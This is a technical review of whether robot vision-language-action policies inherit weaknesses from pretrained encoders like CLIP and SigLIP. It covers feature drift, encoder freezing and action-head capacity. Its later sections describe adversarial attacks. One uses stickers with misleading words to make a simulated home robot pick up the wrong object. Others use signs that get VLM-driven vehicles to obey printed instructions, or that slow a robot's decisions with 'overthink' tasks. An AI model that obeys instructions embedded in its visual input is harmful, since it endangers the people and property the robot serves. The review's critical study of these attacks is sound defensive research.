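The flaw causes a failure only if every condition holds. If the weights do descend from SigLIP, and each of the other four conditions holds with probability 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability of failure is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. For two robots to fail together, every condition must hold in both.

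We mostly know which pretrained encoders the open policies in the inventory started from. Robot training can't remove a flaw from a frozen encoder, such as those in RDT-1B and SmolVLA, although later layers may learn to ignore the affected features. Fine-tuning can change the encoder, so we need measurements to tell whether a flaw remains.

### How far the features move

An obvious measurement is to run the same images through a model before and after robot training and compare the features. Researchers often use linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features before and after, with one row per image and one column per feature, and subtract each column's mean. Then

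$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) used CKA in *VLA-Trace* to compare the features of OpenVLA and π0.5 at three stages: the original VLM, the policy after general robot training, and the policy after further training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. In OpenVLA, the features at image positions changed most and the text features stayed close to the original. In π0.5, the text features changed much more. Both policies include a vision encoder descended from SigLIP So400m, so a common starting point doesn't guarantee similar changes. However, the team averaged features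 within the layers that process images and words together, so the changes they measured could come from the encoder, the projector or the language model.

In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested how robot training changes the encoders' features. They started from the VLMs behind OpenVLA and π0, trained policies on Google's RT-1 robot demonstrations, and extracted encoder features for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After robot training, the classes overlapped more in a two-dimensional plot, and a linear classifier trained on the features was less accurate. Robot training had therefore damaged the encoders' general features. However, the CIFAR-10 classes are animals and vehicles, which a tabletop arm rarely needs to recognize, and the results don't show whether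 robot training also removed any of the encoders' original weaknesses.

The losses also seem selective. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with the Prismatic VLM it was trained from. They showed both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was present, and extracted the middle-layer features for the object's name. These features formed a separate cluster for each object in the Prismatic VLM, but the clusters overlapped in OpenVLA. OpenVLA's attention also spread to the background and to the wrong objects.

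Kachaev and colleagues also built a simulated test in which an arm must place a carrot on the board with a named picture, such as a yield sign, a laundry symbol or an upward arrow. The carrot is always easy to grasp, so failures should mostly reflect misunderstanding. The parent VLM can't move an arm, so they asked it whether the board was there and where it was. OpenVLA did much worse than its parent in nearly every category, with the largest drops on traffic signs, arrows, public-information signs and weather icons. It matched its parent only on color, which they suggest survives because it is useful for control and common in robot data.

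Answering a question and moving an arm are different tests, so some of the gap may not come from vision. The encoder could also still distinguish a yield sign from a stop sign while the rest of the policy no longer connects the difference to the instruction. In that case, a yield sign on the table might still disrupt a policy that can't follow "put the carrot on the yield sign".

For numbers on patch tokens, we have to look outside robot policies. *ALPS* (2026) trained SigLIP 2 and CLIP further for world models, networks that predict how a scene will change, and compared their last-layer patch tokens with the originals on 5,000 photographs. CKA was 0.74 for SigLIP 2 and 0.59 for CLIP. Lowering the encoder's learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ raised SigLIP 2's value to 0.81. At the lower rate, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.97 for the pooled vector but 0.88 for the patch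 tokens. A test of the pooled vector could therefore understate the change in the tokens a policy reads. Describing an encoder only as "fine-tuned" also omits the learning rate, which matters a good deal.

Even a perfect measurement of drift wouldn't show whether a particular flaw survived. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's CKA with the original model to 0.40. Penalizing departures from the original features kept CKA at 1.0, but individual features could still change. CKA compares how the two models arrange a whole set of images, and an encoder's response to printed words may be only a small part of that arrangement. The response could therefore disappear while CKA stays high, or persist while CKA falls.

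Robots that run the same base policy are probably more alike than robots whose makers each started from a VLM. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the faster follow-up to OpenVLA, fine-tuned on four different LIBERO task suites. The average features of any two versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 in the middle of the language model and at least 0.973 in the last layer. Switching from discrete to continuous actions changed the late layers more than switching tasks did. These averages cover only 30 to 50 images and can hide differences on individual images. All the versions started from OpenVLA, so the comparison can't reveal changes they inherited from it.

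Few studies directly test what a policy's encoder still represents. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, September 2026) proposes testing whether small networks can be trained to recover depth and object outlines from the encoder features of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a relative of π0, but has no results yet.

### Freezing lowers success in one study and raises it in another

Freezing an encoder during robot training is another way to learn how much it needs to change. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned several VLMs into policies with the same minimal recipe. They added one learnable token to the input and a small network that converted the language model's output for that token into actions. Together, these additions made up less than 1% of the weights. Each policy received one camera image and the instruction but no joint angles, so it couldn't use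 the arm's position to compensate for poor vision.

The team tested its policies in three simulators but compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders in only two, Calvin and SimplerEnv. In Calvin, a policy trains in three environments and then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth. Its score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain. In SimplerEnv, a policy trains on recordings of a real arm and then attempts four simulated tasks 24 times each. Each cell below gives the score with a fine-tuned encoder first and the score with a frozen encoder second.

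| VLM | Encoder's origin | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv (% success) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaliGemma | SigLIP So400m | 3.506 → 0.495 | 55.25 → 13.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Alibaba's own | 3.856 → 2.855 | 48.00 → 23.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Alibaba's own | 4.057 → 2.823 | 46.75 → 25.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | SigLIP 2 Large | not tested | 56.3 → 27.6 |

Freezing the vision encoder reduced PaliGemma's performance most, and the model usually failed the first task in a Calvin chain. Freezing the language model's word vectors made almost no difference to any of the three models tested. A shortage of trainable weights alone doesn't explain the drop, because the Qwen 7B model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights with its encoder frozen and did worse than the fully trained 3B model.

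One explanation is that web-trained encoders struggle with computer-generated images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then building a policy on it with the encoder frozen. The policy succeeded 28.0% of the time when only the language model had learned from the actions, about the same as the 27.6% without any such training. Success rose to 45.7% when the encoder had learned from them too. The encoder never saw a simulated image during this training, so it must have learned something useful for control itself. Success was higher still when the encoder was trained at both stages (59.4%) or only at the policy stage (56.3%). With 96 trials per score, the sampling error is about 5 points, so these two scores are effectively tied.

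Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, concluded nearly the opposite, that freezing the vision encoder generally helps. They tested two small policies, MiniVLA-OFT in SimplerEnv and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-90 (90 tasks). Both policies have a DINOv2 and a SigLIP encoder. In SimplerEnv, they measured success on the trained tasks (in-distribution) and with unfamiliar settings or objects (out-of-distribution).

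| Frozen | SimplerEnv, trained tasks (%) | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar (%) | LIBERO-90 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 13.5 | 8.9 | 83 |
| DINOv2 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 89 |
| SigLIP | 31.0 | 29.7 | 73 |
| both encoders | 20.0 | 15.0 | 92 |

Freezing SigLIP alone lowered the LIBERO-90 score by ten points, so even these results don't support freezing as a general rule. The team also tested VLA-Adapter on LIBERO suites it wasn't trained on, but every version averaged below 5%, too low to compare them.

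The number of encoders explains part of the disagreement. PaliGemma has only one, so freezing it keeps every part of the visual input from adapting. In MiniVLA-OFT, freezing either encoder leaves the other trainable, and those versions did best in SimplerEnv. Freezing both lost much of the gain.

The baselines matter even more, I think it is fair to conclude from the scores on SimplerEnv's four standard tasks, which both teams used.

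With the vision encoders fully frozen, the policies of Zhang and colleagues scored between 13% and 28%, and MiniVLA-OFT scored a similar 20%. Fine-tuning everything raised the scores of Zhang and colleagues' policies to between 47% and 56% but lowered MiniVLA-OFT's score to 13.5%. The exact cause of this difference is unclear because MiniVLA-OFT's language model has only half a billion parameters and the two teams' training recipes differ.

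Whether the test scenes are familiar doesn't fully explain when freezing the encoder helps. MiniVLA-OFT gained most from a frozen DINOv2 on unfamiliar scenes, where a policy can't rely on what it memorized. But freezing hurt badly on Calvin, whose test environment is also absent from training. Calvin changes the surroundings, while the SimplerEnv tests of Huang and colleagues also introduce new objects and categories. Web-trained features may help more with new objects than with new surroundings.

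Freezing the encoder can replace one kind of failure with another, as one task shows. When Huang and colleagues watched a policy try to put a bowl on a plate, the fully fine-tuned version reached for a cabinet instead. The version with a frozen encoder grasped the bowl but failed to place it accurately, which they attribute to poor depth perception.

### Similar averages can hide different errors

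In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Yale changed only the policy's vision encoder. They trained each version for 300,000 steps on demonstrations of 18 tasks in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, and ran 100 trials per task.

| Vision encoder | Robot training | Average success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | frozen | 32.6 |
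| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | fine-tuned | 55.6 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | fine-tuned | 54.1 |
| SigLIP So400m, from PaliGemma 2 | fine-tuned | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL's encoder | fine-tuned | 51.8 |

Fine-tuning the vision encoder added 23 points, while the choice among fine-tuned encoders made a difference of at most 3.8. Sun and colleagues don't rank the fine-tuned encoders, because the sampling error on each average is about 1.2 points and they trained each version only once. They froze only one of the vision encoders, so the table doesn't show how much SigLIP would lose if frozen. Fine-tuning the language encoder made no measurable difference. They suggest that the two encoders differ because instructions use ordinary English, whereas the robot's gripper and workspace don't appear in web images.

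An encoder's origin, then, seems to have little effect on average success on trained tasks once the encoder has learned from enough demonstrations. But we can't tell from averages whether training also erased the encoders' different weaknesses, because two policies with the same average can fail in different scenes. If each policy fails in 46% of scenes, they could fail in exactly the same scenes or never in the same scene. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together in about 21% of scenes (0.46 × 0.46).

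The tests also include few inputs that trigger the weaknesses of CLIP and SigLIP. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the demonstrations, so if no demonstration includes a misleading label, the loss doesn't reward the encoder for ignoring one. The encoder's response to such labels may weaken as a side effect of other changes, or it may remain intact. Sun and colleagues tested only skills that appear in the training data, so a high score is compatible with either outcome.

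### What the action head lets through

A flaw that survives training can affect a robot's actions only if the policy uses its image features to choose them, and there is good evidence that policies do. When Shi and colleagues blocked π0.5's action generator from attending to the image tokens, success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 93.5% to 0%, and success on the three other task suites was at most 4%. Blocking the text tokens instead left success above 96% on those three suites.

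Blocking image tokens in the same way reduced OpenVLA's success less on some suites. On tasks about spatial arrangement, success fell from 75.5% to 44.0%. By the time OpenVLA generates an action, its text tokens already contain information from the image. When the team also blocked the text tokens from receiving that information, success fell to zero on every suite. These tests show that the policies need visual information, but not that they use the specific features that are flawed.

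The way a policy represents actions might limit how much of that information reaches them. *The Compression Gap* (Shiba, 2026) compared two kinds of policy on ten LIBERO tasks. One was a diffusion policy, which refines noise into continuous movements much as π0 does. The other chose from a fixed vocabulary of discrete action tokens. Shiba trained each policy with ResNet-18, an older and much smaller convolutional encoder, and with SigLIP.

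| Action head | Policy size | ResNet-18 (%) | SigLIP (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| continuous | medium | 36.4 | 57.6 | 21.2 |
| continuous | large | 44.0 | 70.0 | 26.0 |
| discrete | medium | 53.8 | 57.4 | 3.6 |
| discrete | large | 48.0 | 58.4 | 10.4 |

The proposed explanation comes from information theory. A chain of processing steps can't pass on more information than its narrowest step allows. The discrete policy describes 32 future actions with eight tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, so its capacity is at most

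$$8 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 80 \text{ bits}$$

If the weaker encoder already fills those 80 bits, a better encoder can't add anything. The continuous policy has no such fixed limit.

Further experiments support this account only in part. With the continuous head, success rose to 62.8% with SigLIP 2 and 63.8% with DINOv2, but with the discrete head it fell to 44.2% and 51.0%, when a full channel should have kept it level. Shiba also enlarged the vocabulary, which should have made the encoder matter more. The gain from SigLIP rose from 3.6 to 15.2 points with 1,920 tokens, then fell to 4.0 with 4,375. The 15.2-point gain, which Shiba treats as the main causal evidence, comes from a sudden fall in the ResNet score and could be due to chance, since each setting had only one training run. The scores are also the best that each run reached at any point in training.

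The discrete head in this study also has unusually little capacity. OpenVLA outputs discrete tokens too, but it uses seven per action with 256 options each, which gives 56 bits per action, or 1,792 bits over 32 actions. Shiba suggests that other discrete schemes may hit a similar limit, but that seems doubtful for OpenVLA's, which has over 20 times the capacity.

A bigger problem with treating a narrow action head as protection against encoder flaws is that choosing the wrong object takes very little information. Eighty bits can distinguish about 10²⁴ movements, and choosing the left mug instead of the right one takes a single bit. A discrete head might blur a small error in the position of a handle, but it would easily pass on the decision to reach for the wrong object. Shiba measured how much a better encoder helps, but a head that gains little from a better encoder can still pass on an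 encoder's mistakes.

Among continuous heads, the design seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues tried four with the same encoders. Two of them, flow matching and diffusion, build up an action over many steps, and the other two produce it in one. Average success stayed between 52.4% and 55.6%, which is consistent with all four passing on visual information about equally well, although average success can't show whether they pass on the same errors.

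### Preserving features also preserves what robots share

Several groups now try to stop robot training from damaging the encoder, because policies with better-preserved features often work better in new scenes. But these methods may also preserve shared weaknesses, since they protect features that different robots inherited from the same pretrained encoder.

The dual encoder of Grover and colleagues is the clearest case. The policy runs each camera frame $o$ through two encoders and joins their outputs:

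$$z = [\,\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o)\,;\ \phi_{\text{train}}(o)\,]$$

The team duplicated π0's single encoder and froze one copy. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so they froze one and trained the other. This change alone raised OpenVLA's success on four SimplerEnv tasks from 35.0% to 55.6%. The full method also writes actions as strings of digits and mixes ordinary image-and-text data into training. With both of those in place, the dual encoder added only 0.3 points on familiar scenes (78.2% to 78.5%) and 3.5 points on scenes with altered backgrounds, lighting and camera positions (73.1% to 76.6%). Most of the full method's benefit therefore came from its other parts.

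If two makers freeze the same checkpoint, their robots share the same flaws in $\phi_{\text{frozen}}$. The trainable encoder may let each policy correct those flaws, but only if they increase the training loss on the demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues prefer a softer constraint. After a normal training step produces new weights $\tilde\theta$, their method can pull them part of the way back to the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

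$$\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the current distance from $\theta_0$ that the latest step added, and $\lambda_k$ sets the strength for each part of the model. $\lambda_k$ is highest for DINOv2, lower for SigLIP, and falls to zero towards the end of the language model. On a real Franka arm, the method raised MiniVLA-OFT's average success from 40.0% to 72.5% on four trained tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered versions, with ten trials per task. The benefit was less consistent in simulation, where OpenVLA-OFT improved from 8.7% to 17.1% on unfamiliar SimplerEnv scenes but didn't improve on the trained tasks.

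A little geometry shows why such constraints make policies more alike. If training keeps the encoders of policies A and B within a distance $\gamma$ of a common ancestor $\theta_0$, then

$$\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert \le \lVert\theta_A-\theta_0\rVert+\lVert\theta_0-\theta_B\rVert \le 2\gamma$$

A tighter constraint therefore also keeps the two encoders closer to each other, which makes similar responses more likely, though not certain.

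During fine-tuning, Kachaev and colleagues penalize a policy when its visual features drift away from those of a separate, fixed vision model, called the teacher. This improved success on unfamiliar scenes by up to 10% in relative terms. If several makers chose the same teacher, their policies might become more similar as they moved towards its features, including its mistakes, even if they started with different encoders.

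Preserving the pretrained encoder may still be a good choice for an individual maker, since it could make each robot more reliable even if it made simultaneous failures more common. As an invented example, suppose two policies each fail in half of all scenes, for unrelated reasons, so that both fail in a quarter of scenes. Preservation might reduce each policy's failures to 35% of scenes but raise the share where both fail to 30%. The studies above score each policy separately, so we don't know how often this happens.

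The effect also depends on which encoder a maker freezes. Huang and colleagues found that freezing DINOv2 worked better than freezing SigLIP on LIBERO-90 (89% against 73%) and slightly better on unfamiliar SimplerEnv scenes (33.6% against 29.7%). A maker who followed that result would keep DINOv2's features in common with other robots and let SigLIP's diverge. Policies like π0 don't have that option because SigLIP is their only encoder.

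## Does printed text mislead robots as it misleads CLIP?

Being misled by text is the easiest of CLIP's known weaknesses to demonstrate, since it takes only a pen and a sticky note. In 2021, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP named the label instead of the object. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites this result and reports that stickers led a simulated household robot to pick up the wrong object.

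A sticker may be able to fool any robot with a CLIP-style encoder, but these two results are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The robot in the sticker study used CLIP as a classifier, and policies such as OpenVLA and π0 don't.

### How a written word changes CLIP's answer

CLIP's vision transformer has one token for each square patch of the image, plus a class token that doesn't correspond to any place in the image. The class token collects information from the patch tokens, and CLIP uses it to compute the pooled vector.

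Attention heads, several in each layer, move the information between tokens. A head adds to token $i$ the mixture

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head takes from token $j$, and the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. If token $i$ is the class token and a head puts most of its weight on squares that contain writing, the writing will strongly affect CLIP's answer.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced typographic attacks to a small number of such heads. They pasted the name of a wrong category onto photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and ran them through five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. At every layer they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to name the object and the other to name the pasted word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy on the word stayed low through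 the early layers, jumped in the second half, and passed 99% by the last layer in all five models.

To find the attention heads responsible, the team pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 other photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on that strip. A few heads in the second half of the base-size model scored far above the rest. The highest-scoring head also responded to watermarks and copyright notices in ordinary photographs, so its response wasn't limited to the way the team pasted text.

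The team then switched off heads one at a time, starting with the highest scores. They kept a head off only if that improved accuracy on the photographs with pasted words, and stopped before accuracy on clean photographs fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of a model's heads. In the large model (ViT-L), pasted words had cut accuracy from 79.8% to 51.9%. Switching off the heads raised it to 72.2%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The largest gain among the five models was 22.06 percentage points.

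These heads cause the errors. When Hufe and colleagues left the heads on but made the class token attend more to itself and less to the image squares, the pasted words lost influence, and the opposite change gave them more.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) had earlier tried a repair on the text side, leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and learning one extra token to insert before each category name. Hufe and colleagues compared the two repairs on the large OpenCLIP model. The table below gives accuracy in percent. The first three rows use photographs of real objects with misleading words, and the last three use clean photographs.

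| Test | No repair | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | 54.40 | 62.20 | 71.00 |
| Disentangling (180 photographs) | 50.56 | 82.78 | 60.56 |
| PAINT (110 photographs) | 61.81 | 71.82 | 76.36 |
| ImageNet-100, clean | 79.76 | 81.70 | 79.52 |
| Food-101, clean | 90.48 | 89.83 | 89.31 |
| Aircraft, clean | 36.36 | 32.94 | 34.62 |

Neither Dyslexify nor Defense-Prefix is clearly better. Dyslexify leads on the largest of the three attack sets, while Defense-Prefix leads by 22 points on Disentangling, which covers only 20 objects and 8 words. On PAINT, they differ by five photographs. CLIP still makes many errors with either method. Both also act on parts of CLIP that a VLA normally doesn't use. Defense-Prefix changes the input to the text encoder, and Dyslexify changes only the class token.

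### SigLIP is harder to mislead than CLIP

Most policies in the inventory use vision encoders descended from SigLIP, so results on CLIP are only a rough guide to them. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested both. Nine people photographed 1,162 scenes, each with an object and a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". For comparison, the team digitally covered the writing with the note's own color. A model answered correctly if its image vector was closer to the vector for the object's name than to the one for the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

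Across 99 contrastive models, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The full list runs from slight gains, in models that already recognized the objects poorly, to a loss of 66.93 points. (Iranmanesh and Liu give the range as 2.67 to 66.37 points, but the 2.67 is for GPT-4o, which isn't one of the 99.) The table shows the models most relevant to robots.

| Encoder | Writing covered (%) | Writing visible (%) | Where developers use it |
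| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large, 336 pixels | 99.22 | 33.85 | LLaVA, a family of VLMs |
| SigLIP So400m, 224 pixels | 99.74 | 84.07 | OpenVLA and π0, after further training |
| SigLIP So400m, 384 pixels | 99.66 | 85.44 | RDT-1B, frozen |

OpenAI's CLIP chose the written word in about 770 of the 1,162 scenes, and SigLIP did so in about 185. SigLIP still has the weakness, but anyone using the CLIP demonstrations to predict a SigLIP-based robot's errors would expect about four times as many as it would make, even if the robot classified images the way these models do.

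The sigmoid loss may explain only part of the difference. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared CLIP and SigLIP models trained on the same captioned images, SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%. Each average covers two models, and nearly all of the gap comes from the larger pair (SigLIP 73.9%, CLIP 61.4%), since the smaller pair differed by one point.

Training data seems to matter at least as much. The list includes base-size models with the same architecture that the OpenCLIP team trained on different collections of web images, and their accuracy with the writing visible ranged from 68% to 92%. A model trained on an unfiltered collection called CommonPool reached 88.7%, but accuracy fell to 71.2% when the collection kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches. The same filter lowered a large model's accuracy from 74.7% to 57.6%. This is probably because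 CLIP gives high ratings to images with the caption's words printed in them, so the filter keeps more of those images. Two encoders can therefore share this weakness without sharing any weights, if their makers filtered the training data with the same model.

The list doesn't include SigLIP 2, so there is no figure for GR00T N1.5 or N1.7. The first SigLIP isn't a safe substitute, because SigLIP 2's extra training on captions and locations could change the result in either direction. It could make the encoder harder to mislead by helping it separate a note from the object beside it, or easier to mislead by helping it read the note.

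### Adding a language model

A VLM resembles a robot policy more closely than CLIP alone does, since its language model usually receives the patch tokens. Westerhoff and colleagues showed several VLMs the same photographs and asked which was in the picture, the object or the thing named on the note.

| VLM | Writing covered (%) | Writing visible (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 |
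| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 |

π0.7 builds on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so this is probably the closest published result to a current robot policy. SigLIP alone lost about 15 points when the writing was visible, but this small Gemma model, with its tailored SigLIP, lost 39. Something in the tailoring, the language model or the way the two connect made it easier to mislead, unless the change of test from comparing vectors to answering a question explains the gap.

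The LLaVA models all use OpenAI's CLIP encoder, which scored 33.85% by itself, but the 34B model scored 84.85%. CLIP classifies with a single pooled vector. In most scenes where that vector matched the written word, the encoder's output must still have identified the object, because the language model has no other source of information about the picture. A larger language model may be better at telling the object from the word, though the 13B model did no better than the 7B model, and the models differ in more than size.

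Westerhoff and colleagues also tested whether an encoder that is less easily misled by printed text makes a VLM less easily misled. They trained a 7B LLaVA with CLIPA, an encoder of similar architecture that loses 25 points in the two-vector test, where OpenAI's loses 65. The new model scored 89.7% with the writing covered and 45.5% with it visible, compared with 97.2% and 54.7% for the original. It lost 44 points, slightly more than the original's 42. The team tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so the result may partly reflect a poor fit between the encoder and the language model. It is still a reason not to rank robots by how well their encoders do as classifiers.

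Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question didn't help either, and the VLMs' accuracy barely changed.

### Stickers in simulated homes

Iranmanesh and Liu put the attack in front of a robot that moves and picks things up, in a simulator. They used HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a robot must find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. Their robot worked in stages:

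1. An object detector called DETIC draws a box around each thing it finds in the camera image.
2. CLIP compares the contents of each box with the name of the goal.
3. If the best match scores above 0.28, the robot labels that thing as the goal, whatever DETIC called it.
4. The robot stores the label in a three-dimensional map of the home and later uses the map to decide where to go and what to pick up.

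In each trial, the researchers placed one sticker with the goal's name on a flat surface closer to the robot's starting point than the real goal, so the robot usually saw the sticker first.

Iranmanesh and Liu chose the threshold of 0.28 from CLIP's scores in trials without stickers, where true goals scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. They argue that a sticker reading "cup" should score about as high as a real cup, because CLIP compares both with the same word. If both scored 0.29 (an invented value), the 0.28 threshold would accept both, and any threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also reject the cup.

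The argument is sound if the scores are that close, but the study doesn't report the stickers' scores. The researchers do say that the sticker never passed 0.28 in the 19 trials where the attack failed, which they attribute to bad viewing angles and obstructions. They also call 0.28 the only workable threshold, although their own figures show that any threshold between 0.25 and 0.28 would separate goals from other objects. A threshold in that range would only make it easier for a sticker to pass.

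The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of those, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of the sticker, because the bounding box around the knife also contained the writing behind it. The map made the problem worse by storing the wrong label. In several trials, the robot labeled the sticker as the goal, explored for a few more seconds, and then used the stored label to return and pick it up without checking again.

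### What the sticker study can't tell us about VLAs

HomeRobot normally relies on DETIC for labels, and Iranmanesh and Liu say that DETIC isn't susceptible to printed words. They added the vulnerable part, CLIP, to represent other robots that use it to name objects, and let it overrule DETIC. They acknowledge this change, and it is a fair way to study what happens after CLIP makes a mistake. But the 67.8% figure comes from a robot that accepts any match above a fixed score and never checks it again. They also report fooling EmbCLIP, an existing navigation robot with a CLIP encoder, but give no success rate for it.

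The simulator also made picking unrealistically easy, because the robot only had to get close enough to an object for the simulator to attach it to the gripper. A real gripper would often fail to lift a flat sticker from a table, so many of the 37 sticker pickups might have been failed grasps, which are less alarming than delivering the wrong object. The robot completed a delivery in only 7 of the 40 successful attacks. In the other 33, it carried the sticker or the knife to the destination but failed to put it down, as had also happened with the right object when no sticker was present.

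The 59 trials came from a set of 1,199. Without any sticker, the robot completed the task in 10 trials and failed only at the last step in another 49. It never found the object in 860, and it failed at the pickup or on the way to the destination in 280. Iranmanesh and Liu reasonably dropped these 1,140 trials, because they couldn't have attributed a failure in them to the sticker. The remaining 59 may therefore be unusually easy scenes with clear views, in which a sticker is also easy to read. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

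The researchers also report no control trials with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, only trials with the sticker and trials without one. The writing is still very probably the cause, since it is hard to see why CLIP would match a blank sticker to "cup". These controls would matter much more for a VLA, because any strange new object might disturb the robot's movement.

Iranmanesh and Liu didn't test a VLA. They cite the SCAM results to conclude that OpenVLA and other SigLIP-based policies inherit the same vulnerability. But those results come from using SigLIP as a classifier, which OpenVLA doesn't do.

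The three knives deserve more attention than the 37 stickers. A sticker reading "cup" acts as a decoy if the robot picks up the sticker itself. But if the robot picks up a knife because the word "cup" is visible behind it, the word has changed how the robot identifies a different object, which is much closer to what Goh and colleagues saw. The study has only three such cases, and all of them depend on cropping out a box and reducing it to one vector, which VLAs don't do.

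### When a robot reads a sign and obeys it

Some printed-text attacks on robots have little to do with confused encoders. CHAI, by Burbano and colleagues (2026), targets drones and ground vehicles that use a VLM to decide where to go, and it works by getting the VLM to treat a sign as an instruction. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the attackers optimize both the sign's wording and its appearance, and succeed more than 87% of the time in tests with real robotic vehicles.

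Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, use signs to delay a robot's decisions. Their signs combine tasks such as an acceleration problem, an ethical dilemma and a request for pseudocode, so that the VLM writes a very long answer before deciding whether to brake. In tests on road scenes, the most effective sign made one model take almost seven times as long to respond.

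The encoder works correctly in both attacks, since they succeed only if the robot reads the sign correctly. When CLIP labels a clock as a taxi, by contrast, its encoder has confused the text in the image with the object. Making an encoder better at separating text from objects would not protect a robot from a sign with written instructions, and might even make the sign easier to read.

If confusion arises in the encoder, robots with related encoders are the most likely to share it. Obeying printed instructions depends mainly on the language model and its training, so two robots with the same SigLIP checkpoint could respond quite differently to the same sign. A slowdown attack shouldn't work on OpenVLA, because OpenVLA produces exactly seven tokens per action regardless of the image.

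### Can a word mislead a VLA?

The mechanism that Hufe and colleagues found in CLIP works through the class token, so it can't work the same way in policies that use the patch tokens, or in SigLIP, which has no class token.

Printed text could still mislead VLAs. SigLIP's pooled vector is a mixture of its patch tokens, so the written words that misled SigLIP in 185 scenes must have been present in those tokens in some form, and a policy like π0 receives all of the tokens.

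Whether printed text misleads a robot depends on which image tokens carry the word. Suppose a robot is told to pick up a mug, and it sees a can with a note on it reading "mug". If only the tokens for the note carry the word, the language model receives the can and the writing as separate information and may be able to tell them apart. But attention can also copy the word into tokens for the can's bare metal. Those tokens would then represent something partly like a mug, and later layers would have trouble correcting the mistake.

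Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, offer some evidence that the patch tokens matter. They looked for heads that respond to text by probing each one with random directions $u$ in the space of its outputs. Let $V_j$ be how strongly square $j$ points along $u$, and $F_i$ how strongly the head's output at token $i$ does. The effect of attending slightly more to square $j$ is

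$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=A_{ij}\,(V_j-F_i)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the raw attention score that determines $A_{ij}$. The effect is large when token $i$ already attends to square $j$ and that square has more of the feature than the mixture as a whole. If the squares with the largest effects are those covered by writing, the head is probably reading text.

For VLMs, Liu and colleagues then set the output of these heads to zero for every patch token and report substantial gains in answering questions about images with misleading text. Text carried by the patch tokens therefore does mislead VLMs. The result doesn't show whether the word had spread to the object's own tokens, because answers would also improve if the language model could no longer read the note.

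Such tokens could plausibly affect a robot's movement. To follow "pick up the mug", a VLA has to find the part of the image that fits the word "mug", and a note reading "mug" may fit it quite well. Robot training could weaken this connection, because OpenVLA lost much of its parent's ability to recognize traffic signs and similar pictures, and may have lost some ability to read as well. Training could also strengthen the connection, because food packages usually name their contents, which makes the printed word a useful clue in demonstrations with groceries.

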